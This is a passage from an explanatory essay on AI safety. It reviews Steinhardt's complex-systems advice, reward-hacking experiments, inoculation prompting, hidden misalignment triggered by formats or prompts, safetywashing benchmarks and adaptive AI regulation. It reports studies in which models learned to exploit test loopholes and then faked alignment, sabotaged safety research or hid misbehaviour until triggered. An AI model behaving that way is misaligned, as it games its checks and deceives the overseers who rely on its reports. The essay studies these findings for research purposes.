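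Sometimes a system's reaction cancels nearly all of an intervention's effect. Steinhardt noted that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew less cautious when cases fell and more cautious when they rose. Each patient kept infecting about one other person, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. Adaptive systems can weaken, cancel or reverse an intervention, so knowing that a system is adaptive isn't enough to predict which will happen.

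### Steinhardt's advice and its critics

Steinhardt disclosed that GPT-4 had produced the examples of complex systems and helped with the lessons for AI. The examples illustrate his view, but they aren't a fair sample of what happens when people intervene. He drew six lessons:

| Advice | What it means for AI |
|---|---|
| Use steep penalties instead of gradual ones | Supervise a model well from the start, so that it never learns to fool weak supervisors. |
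| Keep systems diverse | Avoid running many copies of one model, so that different models can check each other. |
| Prevent runaway feedback | Beware of systems that rapidly improve themselves or change their goals. |
| Limit aims | Train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. |
| Make small systems safe first | Teach habits such as accepting shutdown early, instead of relying on later repairs. |
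| Leave some systems unbuilt | Require a strong justification for inherently dangerous systems. |

A model that starts with error-prone supervisors could learn to deceive them and then get better at it as supervision slowly improves. Bacteria evolve resistance in a similar way when a low dose of antibiotics kills only the weakest, whereas a high dose kills them all.

Some evidence supports this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a series of flawed evaluators can teach a model a reusable way of exploiting its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned to cheat when as little as 1 percent of their training examples contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning increased the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task, so even supervision that is 99 percent clean may not be clean enough. One reader of Steinhardt's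 essay objected that high-quality supervision won't exist once models are much more capable than their supervisors. The advice is most useful while people can still check the models' work.

Steinhardt himself saw a problem with diversity: models with different goals might compete, and competition could push the whole group toward worse behavior than any one of them would show alone. He credited the idea of limited aims to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Anthropic's later experience with Mythos 5 gives it some support. That model reasoned in a more biased way than a version trained on more tasks about respecting limits. Companies have largely gone against the advice on feedback, since they now use AI to speed up AI development.

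Another reader complained that most of Steinhardt's examples describe a single attempt at control. A city that finds its new highway full can charge drivers a fee, watch what happens and adjust the fee. This objection is good, and it applies to most stories about unintended consequences. But repeated attempts help only if mistakes are reversible and the results arrive before the system has changed too much. The results also have to be accurate, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested may produce misleading ones.

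The same reader criticized Steinhardt's claim that modularity, the division of a system into separate parts, is almost impossible to achieve in complex systems. Steinhardt's example was the US government, whose branches have found ways to extend their power despite the separation between them. The reader correctly replied that Steinhardt never asked whether things would have been worse without that separation. The example shows that the separation is imperfect, but imperfect separation can still be much better than none, as in Simon's building.

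### When training rewards cheating

The best test of these ideas on networks concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes, and included hints about the loopholes in the instructions. The models learned to exploit them, then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people, pretending to be aligned and sabotaging safety research. This form of emergent misalignment arises from an ordinary flaw in training.

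The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed the misbehavior in tests resembling a chat, but that up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

The researchers got better results from a much smaller change, adding a statement to the training instructions that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the tests for it didn't include the statement. The researchers call this *inoculation prompting* and suggest that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the association. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun to use the method in training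 Claude.

Other groups have found parts of the same pattern. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that a small reasoning model became more deceptive about its tool use as it learned to cheat on programming tests, while a comparison model became less so. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method in four settings, including flattery and toxic replies, and it reduced the unwanted behavior in all of them. In the flattery experiment, however, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

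*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with a Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. Models that learned to cheat became misaligned, but those whose instructions permitted cheating scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat. The paper also mentions another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, which found no measurable benefit from the permission.

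Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that those four runs would score highest is 1 in 126.

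This is the clearest case of an intervention backfiring inside a network. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and misalignment, strengthened it. The result is also a reason for caution about Steinhardt's advice to build good habits in early, because the model's answers did not indicate how it would react to later training.

### Misbehavior that hides

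Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only conceal it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful answers. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent when the model was instructed to answer in a format resembling computer code.

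Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions incorrectly under an instruction to do so. When that instruction returned during testing, 11.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, or 21.6 percent if another model had written the training answers. In another experiment, models learned from 90 biographical examples to answer as Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, they gave his name as theirs in 31 percent of tests. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so unless the inoculating instruction returned, in which case they nearly always did. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

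These experiments used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning, and they may exaggerate the problem for Anthropic's method. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when a model learned from its own answers or when the training data included written reasoning. In one comparison, including reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Anthropic's training uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning.

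Together, the studies are better evidence that a small intervention can change a network's behavior than that networks resist control. One added statement removed most of the misbehavior, and nothing suggests that the network acted to preserve its earlier behavior. Dubiński and colleagues explain the misbehavior that remained hidden more simply. Training can reduce error by changing a model's behavior generally or only in certain contexts, and the remedies mainly affect its general behavior.

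The history also supports the view that repeated attempts help. Within about a year, researchers found a problem, reduced it and learned where some of it remained. A developer who stopped after the first good test result would have missed what remained.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research communities can also use an intervention for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In their fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside warned about *capabilities externalities*, side effects of safety research that make AI systems more powerful in general. They thought greater power could either help or harm safety, so a better score on a safety test doesn't establish that total risk has fallen.

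Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general capabilities. Suppose that safety scores usually rise by 2 points for every 1-point rise in capabilities. If a new method raises capabilities by 3 points and safety by 7, the rise in capabilities would account for 6 of the 7 safety points. They would call only the remaining point an improvement in the balance between safety and capabilities.

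Some safety goals need to be split up before researchers can work on them without also increasing general ability. For example, a model could become more truthful by knowing more, stating its confidence more accurately or reporting its beliefs more honestly. The first is a gain in general ability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on the other two. They are also wary of training models on people's preferences, because people prefer smarter models.

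One objection is that some safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't need them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. This answer was reasonable in 2022, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to study large groups of agents, since a company may keep the relevant models to itself.

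### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) measured how far safety tests can be told apart from tests of general ability. It collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each group, it combined the scores into the weighted sum that best separated the models, known as the first principal component. This component captured 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' scores.

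They then compared this ranking with the ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models have the same order on both tests except that the top two change places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and reversed rankings give −100 percent. In the results for chat models, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

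| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks for evading safeguards | −31% |
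| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, which is about as strong as the first four safety tests' correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined have this problem. Hendrycks helped create ETHICS, so the finding counts against some of his own earlier work.

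A company can raise its score on such a test by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They write that ordinary research is also labeled safety research when a well-known safety team does it, or when applicants describe it that way to win a grant. They add that warnings from a test's creators do little to prevent misuse. For example, one bias test included an easier version for comparison only, yet Google DeepMind reported scores on the easier version as evidence of safety.

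When safety problems have clear measures of success, as advice from 2022 recommended, researchers can adapt by raising their scores in the easiest way, which may have nothing to do with safety.

A high correlation between a safety property and model capability suggests that the property will improve as models do. The property still matters, but safety researchers could work on something else. Negative correlations are more useful to them because they point to problems that get worse by default, such as flattery and knowledge of weapons.

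The study is weaker evidence about capabilities externalities. It shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests, but not that work on those tests makes models more capable. Showing that would require applying a safety method to a model and measuring its general ability before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

The choice of measure can also change the result. Ren and colleagues considered two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score, which rewards correct answers as well as well-calibrated confidence, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. The other measure had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two methods on the same model, but its correlation with accuracy is a reason for caution when comparing different models.

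### Whether concern about safety sped up the race

Critics of the safety community say its externalities include the companies now competing to build AI, because people who feared the technology helped found them. The founders' own statements support this. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted a stronger focus on safety founded Anthropic.

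In 2023 Altman also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know.

It is harder to show that these companies made AI arrive sooner. The best evidence is ChatGPT. OpenAI built it using training on people's preferences, a technique that safety researchers had helped develop, and ChatGPT's success led Google to treat chatbots as an emergency. This was the kind of capabilities externality that Hendrycks and Mazeika had described a few months earlier.

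On the other side, Google invented the Transformer in 2017 and had its own conversational models before ChatGPT. Meta and the Chinese companies joined the race for commercial and national reasons. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but chose not to release it before ChatGPT came out. The computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. That period began well before OpenAI existed, but an average over the whole period can't show whether the newer companies changed the pace.

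Safety concerns very probably helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI probably made the commercial race start sooner. Nobody knows how much sooner, because that depends on when Google or someone else would have released a similar product. The two companies also employ many of the people who do safety research, so even a reliable estimate wouldn't settle whether founding them was a mistake.

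Hendrycks and Mazeika had a more practical objection to founding a company to win the race safely. They strongly doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they argued, putting the same resources into safety research might reduce the risk more. The first point has held up well, since several companies now build models of similar ability.

### Rules for a system that adapts

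Governments face the same difficulty when they regulate companies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies will design their products around legal categories, so that harm moves to places where regulators aren't looking. The paper presents no data and doesn't show how much harm would move. Evasion may cancel only part of the benefit of regulation, just as new drivers may cancel only part of the benefit of widening a road.

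*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) proposes that under such conditions regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should revise the rules as new information arrives, and should accept a lower standard of evidence when harm could spread quickly through connected systems.

The third principle rests on a comparison of costs. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system would cause $1 million of damage if regulators stopped it now, and the damage doubles every month. A six-month study would settle whether the fault is real, but by then the damage would be $64 million. Restricting the system during the study costs $1 million a month. If p is the probability that the fault is real, acting early is cheaper on average when

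6 + p < 64p,

which means when p is above about 10 percent. If the damage grew by only $1 million a month, it would reach $7 million, and early action would never be cheaper, even if the fault were certain to be real. So the case for acting on weak evidence depends on how fast the harm spreads. Kolt and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work this out for specific kinds of AI.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to following the principles. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of computing power, which can happen before its release and before anyone knows what it can do. The Commission can change the threshold or apply the rules to a model below it, which makes evasion harder. It can also restrict or recall a model. But Kolt and colleagues criticize the law for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm,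 because the worst effects in a complex system may be ones nobody foresaw.

California's law for large AI developers fits less well. It also refers to foreseeable risks, and a state agency must recommend updates every year, but those updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Making rules easy to change also makes them easy to abolish. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the frameworks that could adapt, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 was early action, but it was not based on a published risk threshold.
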